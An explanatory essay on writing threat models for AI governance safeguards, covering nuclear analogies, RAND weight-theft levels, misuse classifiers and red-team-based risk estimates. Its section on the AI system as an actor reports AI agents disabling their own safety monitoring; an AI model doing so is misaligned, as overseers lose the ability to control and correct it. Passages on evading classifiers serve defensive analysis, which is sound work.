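# Threat models in AI governance: specifying which actors a safeguard is meant to constrain

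## What a threat model is and why a governance proposal needs one

A threat model is a statement of which actors a safeguard must constrain, what those actors want and can do, and what its writer assumes or leaves out. The term comes from computer security, where engineers write a threat model before deciding how to protect a system. A safeguard is any technical, contractual, legal or organisational measure that aims to stop, slow, detect or punish a harmful act. AI governance, meaning the laws, contracts and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, consists largely of safeguards. Whether a safeguard is good depends on whom it has to constrain. Nuclear governance is the clearest example, because two sets of safeguards cover the same material but guard against different adversaries.

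### One material, two adversaries

Suppose a country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons stores plutonium at a civilian site. The government could secretly take some of it for a bomb, a criminal group could steal it, or a saboteur could blow up the building.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deal with the government. Their visits, seals and cameras go by the name of "safeguards", a narrower use of the word than the one above. In its Safeguards Glossary (2022 edition), the IAEA gives their purpose as verifying what states have undertaken, and deterring states from breaking those undertakings through the risk of early detection. Guards, fences and alarms deal with the thief and the saboteur. This is physical protection, and the state and the operator of the site are responsible for it. (American officials often call this "safeguards" too, which has caused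 a good deal of confusion.)

*International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (Johnston and Maerli, 2003) compares the physical protection of nuclear sites with IAEA inspections. In both, the state owns the building and employs the guards. Physical protection is meant to stop outsiders or disloyal staff, but in an IAEA inspection the adversary is the state itself. A fence is therefore of no use to an inspector, because the guards at the gate work for the state being inspected. Johnston and Maerli nevertheless found a proposal to treat the existing fences at Russian nuclear sites as a help in monitoring Russia.

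Inspections are just as poor a defence against thieves. Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs explain in *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security* that the IAEA times its inspections by how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon parts. "Timely" detection can therefore mean months, and the inspections are concerned with losses of roughly enough material for one bomb. A security system has to detect the loss of a few grams while someone can still catch the thief. They report that some governments wrongly assume that material under IAEA inspection must also be secure.

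The same mistake can affect equipment. According to Johnston and Maerli, American laboratories developed two types of seal for domestic use, and the IAEA later adopted both with very minor changes. Seals meant to detect tampering by a dishonest employee were then used to detect tampering by a government, which can put a million to a billion times more people and money into defeating them. That figure is rough, but it is hard to dispute that a government has far more resources than an employee. The government also has the seals on its own premises between inspectors' visits.

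Both systems rely on accounts of how much material is where. Larsen and colleagues argue that a strong domestic accounting system supplies most of what a state needs for its reports to the IAEA. But accounts kept only for inspectors may treat a whole site as one unit, which is enough to reach a verdict on the state but not enough for a security officer to work out which room the material left.

### The design basis threat

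For the physical protection of nuclear sites, governments describe the adversary in a document called the "design basis threat". The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), a guide for governments, defines it as the attributes of the insiders and outsiders who might attempt theft or sabotage, and against whom a site designs and evaluates its protection. The regulator gives the document to the site's operator, who works out attack scenarios from it, designs defences against them and submits a security plan for the regulator to assess.

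The guide includes a template with one column for armed attackers and another for unarmed ones. The drafter fills in the attackers' number, funding, weapons, explosives, willingness to kill or die, help from insiders, software tools and ability to tamper with the supply chain.

Some of the guide's drafting rules would apply to almost any safeguard. Drafters should ignore existing defences when they judge what an adversary could do. Otherwise they leave an adversary off the list because a fence would stop him, and an operator later removes the fence because nobody on the list requires it. The attributes given to an adversary should also be a combination that a real attacker could have, not simply the worst features of several attackers. Drafters who exclude an adversary should record their reasons, and reconsider if new information undermines those reasons.

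The state must also set a level of capability above which it, rather than the operator, has the main responsibility for defence. For example, a power company does not have to defeat an army, but the document makes clear that someone else must plan for an attack by one.

### The threat model in security engineering

Engineers apply the same idea to software. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes a threat model as an account of the attackers who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their objective. A usable one answers four things:

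- what the safeguard protects;
- from whom;
- what abilities and access that actor has;
- which assumptions the analysis rests on.

A threat model's assumptions are easy to overlook. Internet standards provide a well-known example. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) told designers to assume that an attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between two computers, but that the computers themselves have not been compromised. Arkko later observed that this put some threats in scope and others out. A system built on these assumptions can protect a message from someone tapping the line but do little against someone who has already broken into the recipient's machine. Rescorla and Korver explained that they excluded compromised machines because defending them is extraordinarily difficult, so later engineers could see the assumption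 they had inherited and dispute it.

Many practitioners organise threat modelling around four questions from the security consultant Adam Shostack, which he explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). The first, "What are we working on?", keeps the analysis to the part of a system that people are changing now. The second, "What can go wrong?", is worded plainly so that executives and engineers can both answer it. The third, "What are we going to do about it?", allows for accepting or transferring a risk as well as reducing it, and a team can legitimately respond by recording what it will not do and why. The fourth, "Did we do a good job?", covers whether the work was both effective and efficient.

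None of the four questions mentions an attacker. That suits a software team, which may count both a crash and a break-in as things going wrong. A governance proposal needs to narrow the second question to who could make things go wrong and how able they are. Shostack adds that all threat modelling starts from some perspective and works better when people make that perspective explicit. This matters a great deal in governance, because a ministry, a company and a citizen will each tend to see the danger in a different place.

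Threat modelling also works on safeguards that consist of people. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, meaning that someone watches the system and can intervene. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) point out that debate had focused on whether these overseers are effective and had neglected who might attack them. They drew the overseer as a component linked to the users, the AI system, management and an outside advisory board. An attacker could threaten or bribe the overseer, or get an accomplice hired for the job. The overseer also takes instructions from management, which is another weakness if the rule is meant to restrain management.

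### The actors in AI, and two ways of supplying a model

A few kinds of actor recur in AI governance. Developers are the companies or bodies that train AI models, and users put those models to work. Governments, including their militaries, buy and use models, may build their own, and write many of the rules. Intermediaries stand between developer and user: cloud providers, resellers, contractors, chip distributors and websites that host models for download. Any of these actors may run a safeguard or be the one it has to stop. Rescorla describes the participants in AI systems as "mutually suspicious", and they have some reason to be. A provider and its customer can each be the attacker in the other's threat model, since the customer may try to get help with a bioweapon from the provider's model and the provider may misuse the customer's data.

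How much a safeguard can constrain any of these actors depends heavily on how the developer supplies the model. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run it. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers, while users send requests through a chat window or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and train them further. Initial training costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Rescorla, but adjusting a trained model is relatively cheap, and the smallest models run on a laptop.

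The provider of a hosted model can refuse a request, keep a log or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these once someone has downloaded it, and that person can train away the model's refusals. Rescorla judges such guardrails modestly effective on hosted models and notes that sophisticated users can turn to open ones, which are already powerful enough for many harmful purposes. The best Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, have historically trailed the best closed models by about six months to a year. A rule that requires filters on hosted models therefore constrains mainly people who cannot or will not run their own model. Such a rule may be well worth having, but the proposal should state that it targets these people.

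### What a proposal loses without a threat model

Suppose a bill requires every large developer to employ a team that monitors how people use its model and suspends accounts that show signs of weapons work. Is this enough?

If a bill is meant to constrain amateurs, a red team, which attacks a safeguard to measure how well it works, could test the safeguard using ordinary accounts and limited time. The developer is a sensible party to run the team, since it sees the traffic and usually wants customers who try to get around the safeguard gone.

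If the bill is aimed at a foreign intelligence service, the same monitoring team looks inadequate, and a test by amateurs would prove very little. The service can open many accounts under false names, spread its questions among them and fall back on an open-weight model. If the bill is aimed at the developer itself, or at a defence ministry that is the developer's largest customer, the team reports to the people it would have to stop, which is the same problem as with the Russian fence. The text of the bill is identical in every case, and nobody can say whether it is sufficient, who should run the safeguard or how to test it until the bill specifies the actor.

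Without a threat model, it is also unclear what a proposal leaves uncovered. If a bill expressly covers amateurs and excludes intelligence services, legislators can see that they need another measure for intelligence services, much as a design basis threat leaves the strongest attackers to the state. If the bill does not state that limit, they may assume that no other measure is needed. The IAEA claims similar benefits for the design basis threat: it provides a baseline for evaluating defences, clarifies the operator's duties and gives greater assurance that protection is sufficient. These are the settled views of practitioners, but the IAEA's guide does not compare sites that had a design basis threat with sites that did not.

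A detailed threat model can help an attacker, so the IAEA advises states to treat design basis threats as sensitive. But a state can name the actor and still keep the details secret. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its design basis threats in a regulation but keeps most of the analysis behind them out of public view, according to its web page *Threat Assessment*.

Naming an actor can also sound like an accusation, particularly when the actor is a government that must consent to the rule. Johnston and Maerli accept that an overly adversarial stance tends to doom an international agreement. The IAEA softens its tone by speaking of providing "credible assurances" to the international community, but the first objective it lists for states with comprehensive agreements is to detect any diversion of declared material.

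Much harm from AI involves no attacker. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* asks engineers to consider who the adversary is and what they want, but also to consider accidental misuse, such as users accepting wrong answers because the errors are hard to spot. A threat model can include these users as actors with access but no hostile aim. It is poorly suited to faults that involve no human choice, and a proposal about those faults needs a different kind of analysis.

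### The actor a rule addresses and the actor it aims at

The person who bears a legal duty is often not the one whose conduct the legislator wants to change. Rules on physical protection bind the operator of a nuclear plant, for example, but their target is the thief. In AI, the target can be even further removed from the person bound by the rule. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) summarises a framework on extreme risks from AI that four US senators published in April 2024. Under the framework, companies that supply computing power would report large purchases and screen their customers, with close attention to foreign persons. The duty would fall on an American cloud firm, but the target might be a foreign developer, or a foreign army that rents computing power through a front company.

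A rule that requires cloud firms to screen their customers works only if the firms comply and the screening catches the customers it was written for. Compliance depends on a firm's costs, its incentives and the penalty for neglect, and the framework specified no penalty. Catching those customers depends on how well they can pass as someone else. A firm could comply fully and still miss all of them, so the number of completed customer checks measures only the firm's compliance.

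Sometimes the actor that must follow a rule is also the actor the rule is meant to guard against. An IAEA safeguards agreement, for example, binds a state and guards against violations by that same state, so the checking has to come from outside. Rules for AI developers raise the same problem when the developers are also the actors to be constrained, and a proposal that leaves all the checking to the developer does not solve it.

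### What policy analysis already asks

Narayanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) offer a method for comparing AI governance proposals. They ask of each one why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They leave out when to govern because proposals rarely discussed the order in which to take measures. They use the answers to derive three questions about the proposal's assumptions: which risks matter and who should have primary oversight, whether the parties given tasks can carry them out, and whether the proposed tools would achieve the objectives.

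Applying the method to five American proposals revealed real weaknesses. Four of the five, for example, assume that there are outside auditors with the capacity and access to examine advanced AI systems, although earlier research had found serious obstacles to this. But "who governs" in this scheme means whoever uses the tools of governance. The method includes no question about whom the tools must constrain or how capable that actor is.

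Three of the proposals (one by the developer OpenAI, the California bill SB-1047 and the senators' framework) assume that preventing the theft of a model is technically feasible. Narayanan and colleagues suggest treating such assumptions as hypotheses to investigate. This one cannot be investigated until the proposals specify who the thief might be, because keeping a model's weights from a major intelligence service is much harder than keeping them from a lone criminal.

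The comparison also includes *Zero Trust AI Governance*, in which civil society groups ask government to monitor AI companies and enforce rules against them. OpenAI's proposal relies mostly on OpenAI's own teams. The two proposals disagree at least partly about what safeguards should target, though the CSET tables present the disagreement as one about who should have oversight. OpenAI's measures deal largely with dangerous models and the people who might misuse them, whereas the civil society groups count the companies themselves among the actors to restrain.

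## How to describe the actors a safeguard must constrain

A threat model starts with a description of each target actor, meaning each person or body that the safeguard has to constrain. A label such as "criminals" or "a hostile state" is too little to work with. A drafter should record seven things about each actor:

- Goal: what the actor wants, and whether a substitute would do. A thief who wants money will move on to an easier victim, but a spy who wants one particular file will not.
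- Skill: what the actor can already do without help.
- Money and time: how many people it can put on the job, for how long and on what budget.
- Access: what it can reach before it starts, such as an ordinary user account, an employee's login or a copy of the weights.
- Legal exposure: whether anyone could realistically sue, fine or arrest it.
- Number: how many such actors there are, and how often each would try.
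- Power over the safeguard: whether it can switch the safeguard off, weaken it or dismiss the people who run it.

The number of actors is easy to overlook because most estimates of an attack's chance of success concern a single attempt. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Someone who tries once has a 1 per cent chance of getting through. If 100 people try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The same filter could be adequate for a service with a few dozen vetted customers but hopeless for one with millions of users.

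### Power over the safeguard

Judging by the standard templates, drafters omit power over the safeguard more often than any other item on the list. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers by their goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, with no separate entry for power over the safeguard. Two more detailed schemes, one from NIST and one from the research organisation RAND, also lack a separate entry for it.

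In computer security, the owner of a system usually writes the threat model to protect their own property, so listing the owner as an attacker would make little sense. AI governance borrows these templates for situations in which the safeguard may need to constrain the owner. Drafters probably also omit the owner because they tend to work for a company or a ministry, and few of them will volunteer to list their own chief executive or minister as a threat.

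An actor can have power over a safeguard without any technical ability. An executive who can tell the monitoring team to stand down needs no hacking skills or budget, and would look harmless on most measures of capability. Power can also be indirect. A large customer can threaten to leave, an investor can replace the board, and a government can change the law under which the safeguard operates. To identify this power, a drafter can ask who employs the people running the safeguard, who pays for it, who can change its rules and who supplies the information it relies on. The description should record any of these roles that the target actor holds.

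### NIST's threat profiles

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) offers AI developers a scheme for describing people who might misuse their models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published this second public draft in January 2025. Its guidelines are voluntary, and no final version appears to have followed.

Before training a model, a developer lists "threat profiles". Each profile links an actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the model's contribution to each task, and the harm itself. The developer also records how it chose the profiles, why it thinks the list is complete enough, and how it will update them. It then estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, accounting for the actors' motives, capacity and number, and the tools they have without the model.

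Laying out the chain of tasks guards against misjudging how much a model helps, because serious harm usually takes several steps and the model may help with only some of them. Someone with excellent instructions may still lack the equipment or materials to follow them. The model's importance depends on whether it gets a particular actor past the step that currently stops them. Help with writing malicious software, for example, matters much more to an amateur than to a team that already writes its own.

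An appendix on cyberattacks distinguishes three ways a model might help attackers. It can let them carry out more attacks with the same staff (automation), succeed more often (attainment), or attempt attacks that were previously beyond them (accessibility). In the institute's worked example, a model automates a task that takes 20 per cent of an attacker's working time. Each attack then takes 80 per cent as long, so the attacker can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many, and the added risk is a quarter of the existing losses from that type of attack. The institute cautions that the real figure could be lower, because extra targets may be harder to break into, or higher, because cheaper attacks may attract new attackers.

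The scheme covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. It is written mainly for developers, so its threat actors do not include the developer as a company, though they do include its employees, who might steal the model or help an outsider steal it.

### RAND's levels of capacity

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) addresses the narrower problem of how to stop someone from stealing a model's weights. It sorts attacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity", each with its own resources.

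| Level | People | Time and budget | Infrastructure and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months, up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access | Criminal hacker groups, disgruntled employees |
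| 4 | 100 people from several professions | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The highest priorities of the most capable states |

The levels describe operations, and one actor can run operations at several levels. A capable criminal group is at level 2 when it scans the internet for careless victims. A powerful state runs level 5 operations only against its top priorities. A drafter therefore has to judge both how strong an actor is and how badly it wants what the safeguard protects.

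To work out what protection each level calls for, the researchers compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, they scored each route's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) at each level of capacity. They assigned the measures against each route to the lowest level at which that route scored above 1, then adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts. This produced five security levels, each of which includes everything in the levels below it. Security level 3, for instance, should probably stop operations at capacity level 3. Eight routes scored 1 at the three lower capacities and higher for states, so a company worried only about criminals could reasonably ignore them.

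The scores are informed judgements, and those for the higher security levels are less certain. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels. Beyond those, some thought that level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve security level 5.

Which actors could plausibly steal an asset depends on what the asset is. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applied the same five capacities to a different asset, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Six of the 44 attack routes it listed were new, including approaches through former employees, conversations that draw out secrets, and reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. A valuable idea may fit into a few sentences, whereas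 the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The experts consulted rated several routes as feasible even at level 1, among them exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees.

The harm from a theft depends partly on what the thief can do with what was stolen. Someone who steals weights needs only enough computing power to run the model. A stolen training method is worth much less to a thief without the computers, data and engineers to apply it, although such a thief could sell it to someone who has them. RAND's levels measure the capacity to steal, so a drafter should separately record an actor's capacity to use what it steals.

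### What a single scale hides

Attackers differ in funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure. RAND's researchers combined these into one scale to allow rough comparisons, and acknowledged that this was a simplification. The single scale works worst for insiders, people with legitimate access who may misuse it.

Capacity level 3 includes both a criminal syndicate and a disgruntled employee. The syndicate has ten professionals and a million dollars but no inside access, while the employee has few resources but may work with the model every day. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same. It acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap, so security level 3 includes both sets. A company that takes "level 3" to mean only criminal gangs could spend heavily on keeping outsiders out and still have little to stop one of its own researchers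 from copying the weights.

Security level 2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company can therefore truthfully claim level 2 with no protection against its own staff. This matters because companies' safety frameworks often define their security levels by the attackers a model should withstand.

The scale also doesn't account for authority, although a ministry that can order a company to hand over its weights has little need to break in. RAND addresses some forms of authority in its protective measures. Security level 4 includes vetting investors and giving the security team the standing to resist pressure from the rest of the company. RAND also warns that its analysis of states mostly assumes a foreign government acting in secret. Companies in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets would find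 it much harder to protect themselves.

The levels are still a useful shorthand for outside attackers. A proposal that uses them should add separate entries for insiders, the company's own government, and anyone who can overrule the security team.

### A worked example: finding software flaws

The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes in a footnote that a criminal organisation and a nation state might use automated discovery of software flaws differently, and so need separate profiles, but it does not write those profiles. The table below shows one way to write them. It combines NIST's four parts with the seven fields, and its figures for people, time and money come from RAND's capacity levels 3 and 4.

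| | Criminal group | Nation state |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Money, from any victim who will pay | Espionage or sabotage against chosen targets |
| Skill | Professionals who rely largely on existing tools | Specialists who can find unknown flaws themselves |
| Money and time | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| Access | Its own attack infrastructure; ordinary or stolen accounts with model providers | State infrastructure and intercepted communications; perhaps its own models |
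| Legal exposure | Arrest and seizure of funds, unless its home state protects it | Legal cover at home; sanctions abroad |
| Number | Many groups, each with many victims | Few states, though the most capable can run over 100 such operations a year |
| Power over the safeguard | Little, unless it bribes staff | Potentially great over companies on its own territory |
| Chain of tasks | Find common flaws in many systems, break in, demand payment | Find a rare flaw in one well-defended system, enter unnoticed, stay |
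| Model's contribution | Mostly automation: more victims for the same effort | Mostly attainment: harder targets come within reach |
| Harm | Many separate losses | Stolen secrets or damaged infrastructure |

The two profiles call for different tests of the model. If it can find common flaws in ordinary websites, it could be very useful to the criminal group, but this is little evidence that it would help the state, which needs flaws in operating systems and firewalls that are much harder to find. The criminal group can also tolerate more failures, because it can let the model try thousands of websites and ignore the misses, whereas a state working against a closely watched target may need the model to succeed on the first try.

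A developer that wrote a single profile for "malicious hackers" would probably blend criminals and states. The profile could easily describe an attacker with a criminal's motives and a state's budget, which would break the IAEA's rule that an adversary's attributes should form a realistic combination.

### Novices and experts in company frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks often make a simpler distinction, between novices and experts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve developers' policies as of December 2025. Under most of these policies, the developer promises stronger protection once a model crosses a threshold, meaning it can help a certain kind of person do a certain kind of harm.

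For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns novices who could create a known threat with the model's help. A model can reach the "Critical" threshold by enabling an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous threat. Anthropic's lower threshold covers people with basic technical backgrounds, and its higher one covers moderately resourced state programmes. Meta's scenarios range from small cells with low or moderate skills to groups with extensive resources.

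Novices and experts are worth distinguishing because helping novices increases the number of people who could cause a known harm, while helping experts may enable a harm that nobody could cause before.

Companies define these labels differently, though. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background, and OpenAI's "novice" also has a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft places someone with that kind of education in a middle tier, above a low-skilled actor and below an expert with PhD-level training. A novice under OpenAI's definition may therefore be a medium-skilled actor under Microsoft's, and is not a complete layperson under either. Two companies could test their models with quite different people and both report that the models give novices no meaningful help.

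These thresholds also concern whom a model could help rather than whom a safeguard could stop. A company might find that its model would help a state weapons programme and respond with filters it has tested only on amateurs. Skill tiers also omit legal exposure and power over the safeguard, so a drafter who borrows them still has most of the seven fields to fill in.

### Harms without an adversary

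Some target actors mean no harm. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried a good deal about employees who give away secrets in casual conversation or conference talks. The seven fields describe such employees well enough: their goal is to do the job or impress a colleague, their access is high, and there may be hundreds of them. But the threat of punishment has less effect on people who do not realise they are doing anything wrong. Careless people also do not study a safeguard to get round it, so their past error rates are a fair guide to future ones, which is rarely true of attackers.

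The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, uses a common formula that treats threat as intent multiplied by capability. Taken literally, the formula implies that an actor without hostile intent poses no threat, so it can leave out people who cause harm unintentionally. The federation offers it only as a rule of thumb, and also discusses harms that have no single culprit. For example, automated trading systems can react to one another and set off rapid market swings, even if each works as its owner intended.

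One way to decide whether a threat model is the right tool is to ask whether the harm would largely disappear if every actor on the list were honest, careful and competent. If so, the actors are worth describing. If not, another kind of analysis will probably do more good.

Accident analysis suits harms that arise from how the parts of a system interact. Normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow set out in 1984, holds that accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, because small failures can combine and spread faster than operators can diagnose them. High-reliability theory, which grew out of studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, is more optimistic. It attributes their safety to practices such as constant monitoring, learning from failures and letting the people closest to a problem halt the work.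 Under either theory, the analyst studies how the parts connect, how fast failures spread and what warning signs appear, rather than an attacker's budget. Accident analysis also covers cases where a model produces a flawed intelligence assessment and an officer believes it, unless somebody planted the error.

Economic policy fits better than a threat model when each actor does something lawful and sensible for itself but the combined effect is harmful. If thousands of firms replace staff with AI, none of them is an attacker, and no filter or customer check will help the people who lose their jobs. Taxes, unemployment insurance and retraining are more relevant. Competition between developers is a mixed case. If they all cut back on safety testing because their rivals have done so, the underlying problem is incentives. But once a common rule exists, a threat model is useful again, because some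 developers may break it.

When something has already gone wrong, it can make sense to handle deliberate and accidental harms together, because the team responding often cannot tell at first whether anyone caused the failure on purpose. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems alongside misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.)

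### The AI system as an actor

An AI system can get round a safeguard without being told to. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). The company had no satisfying explanation. The same month, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) introduced the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls without direction from the operator or an attacker. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems are threat actors in the full sense. According to the Federation of American Scientists, critics object that many demonstrations of such behaviour rely on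 artificial settings. Still, the more than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked threat models of AI systems attacking their own hosts fifth among the field's most cost-effective priorities. A drafter can fill in most of the fields without settling the dispute, because a developer can establish what an agent has access to, how skilled it is, how many copies are running and which safeguards it could alter. An agent's goal is much harder to establish, and nobody can sue or arrest an agent, so the description has to rest mainly on what the agent can reach and change.

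## How to match a safeguard to an actor

After describing the target actors, a drafter can check each proposed safeguard against each actor separately. Five tests cover most of the ways in which a safeguard can miss its target:

1. Must the actor pass through the control point, meaning the place where the safeguard acts?
2. Who operates the safeguard, and can the actor command, buy or replace that operator?
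3. Does the added cost matter to this actor?
4. Would anyone see a breach?
5. Who could then impose a consequence?

The operator of a safeguard is whoever runs it and can switch it off or weaken it.

### How to answer the five tests

To find out whether an actor must pass through a control point, a drafter should list the actor's other routes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that users turned away by one provider may be able to move to a less scrupulous one, perhaps in a hostile country. A route may also be open to only some actors, since even rival nations might agree to refuse service to terrorists. A safeguard still has some value if the other routes are inferior, because an actor whose only alternative is a model that is a year behind is delayed by a year.

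Companies tend to be bad at running safeguards meant to constrain them, even when nobody gives an improper order. An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University draws on two older findings about regulation. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal concluded that firms lack independence, which matters most for monitoring, and that even sincere firms are unlikely to write standards that serve the common interest. Kenneth Bamberger found that corporate routines designed for efficiency can filter out the risk information that a regulator is looking for.

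The same amount of effort deters some actors more than others. Most curious people will give up before spending forty hours on failed attempts, but that is one week's work for a salaried employee.

A breach is visible only if records exist and someone with a reason to care reads them. A provider with millions of users can't read everything, so it tends to notice people who behave unusually. An actor who looks like an ordinary customer may escape notice for a long time.

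Detection achieves little unless somebody can respond. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) borrows a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial, which makes an act harder, and deterrence by punishment, which imposes consequences afterwards. A safeguard can work in either way and need not pass every test. A camera above a shop till doesn't physically stop anyone, but it deters a thief who fears arrest. However, a safeguard does little to constrain an actor who can switch it off, even if it passes the other tests.

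### A misuse classifier against three actors

A misuse classifier is a program that checks users' requests to a hosted model, and often the model's answers, and blocks those that look harmful. The table applies the five tests to a classifier that the developer runs on its own service.

| Test | Novice | Foreign state agency | Developer's management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it pass through the control point? | Usually, unless an open-weight model is good enough | No; it can use an open-weight model, steal weights or train its own | No; staff can run the model without the classifier |
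| Can it control the operator? | No | Perhaps, by bribing or planting an employee | Yes; the operator reports to management |
| Does the cost matter? | Yes; most people give up | Hardly; it pays people to persist | There is no cost |
| Would anyone see a breach? | Often; repeated attempts leave a trail | Less often; it can spread requests over many accounts | Only staff, unless outsiders have access |
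| Who could respond? | The provider can close the account and call the police | The provider can close accounts; governments can impose sanctions | The board, a regulator or a court, if they find out |

The classifier suits the novice well, although its actual performance has to be measured. It may still be worth running against the state agency, because it can push the agency towards a weaker model or a riskier theft.

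The classifier does not constrain management. *Model access for third parties* (2026), which discusses how outsiders have less access to models than a laboratory's staff, says that refusals and similar policies "don't bind insiders". It also reports that in late June 2026 the most powerful internal models were not available to the public at any price. A classifier on the public service did not affect how the companies used those models. Constraining management requires a control point that management can't avoid and an operator it can't dismiss.

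### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of actor can matter:

Expected successes = attempts × share who persist × chance of success

Suppose 1,000 casual users and three state teams each want a model's help with something harmful, and the developer adds a safeguard that takes 40 hours to get around.

| | Attempts | Share who persist | Chance of success | Expected successes |
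|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users, before | 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 50 |
| Casual users, after | 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 1 |
| State teams, before | 3 | 100% | 80% | 2.4 |
| State teams, after | 3 | 100% | 80% | 2.4 |

The total falls from 52.4 to 3.4, so the developer could truthfully announce a 94 per cent reduction. But the state teams' figure does not change, so their share of successes rises from under 5 per cent to about 70 per cent.

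The result changes again if some successes do more damage than others. If each success by a state actor causes 100 times as much harm as one by a casual actor, the safeguard reduces total harm from 290 units to 241, or by only 17 per cent. It is still worth having, but somebody needs to work on the remaining 241 units.

People who persist are probably more capable than those who give up, but the example generously assumes they are not. If a quarter of the 20 persistent users succeeded, there would be five successes instead of one.

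### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

In practice, nobody knows in advance how many people would persist. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the risk using tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The one in the paper concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000.

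The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. A red team then tries to get the model to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests each member succeeds with and how long it takes. Graders score every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as the model would give without safeguards).

The main test leaves out account bans because they would constantly interrupt it. Instead, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts adjust that time for illegal methods that the team can't try.

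The developer feeds the results into what the paper calls an "uplift model". For any situation, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from each success, *f(t)* describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. This is the same multiplication as in the worked example, except that persistence and success now vary with time and each success carries a cost.

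Safeguards enter the calculation as delay. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a novice can make good use of five answers a day and needs 100 of them. Without safeguards that takes 20 days. If the red team's results suggest that getting 100 requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. In the paper's notation,

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

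where *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is how many the novice makes per day and *E(r)* is the time spent on evasion. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model, subtracts the risk with no model at all, and compares the difference with a limit it has set beforehand. (The printed formula for the risk with no model uses the success curve for the unprotected model, which appears to be a slip.)

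Only one of the inputs comes directly from the red team:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team measurements, extrapolated, with some expert adjustment for bans |
| Chance of success with an unprotected model; requests per day | Expert estimates informed by tests of the model's capabilities |
| Number of attempts; time novices will invest; damage per success; chance of success with no model | Expert estimates |

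The risk estimate is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage per success. If the experts are wrong by a factor of ten about either, the estimate is off by the same factor, however careful the red team was.

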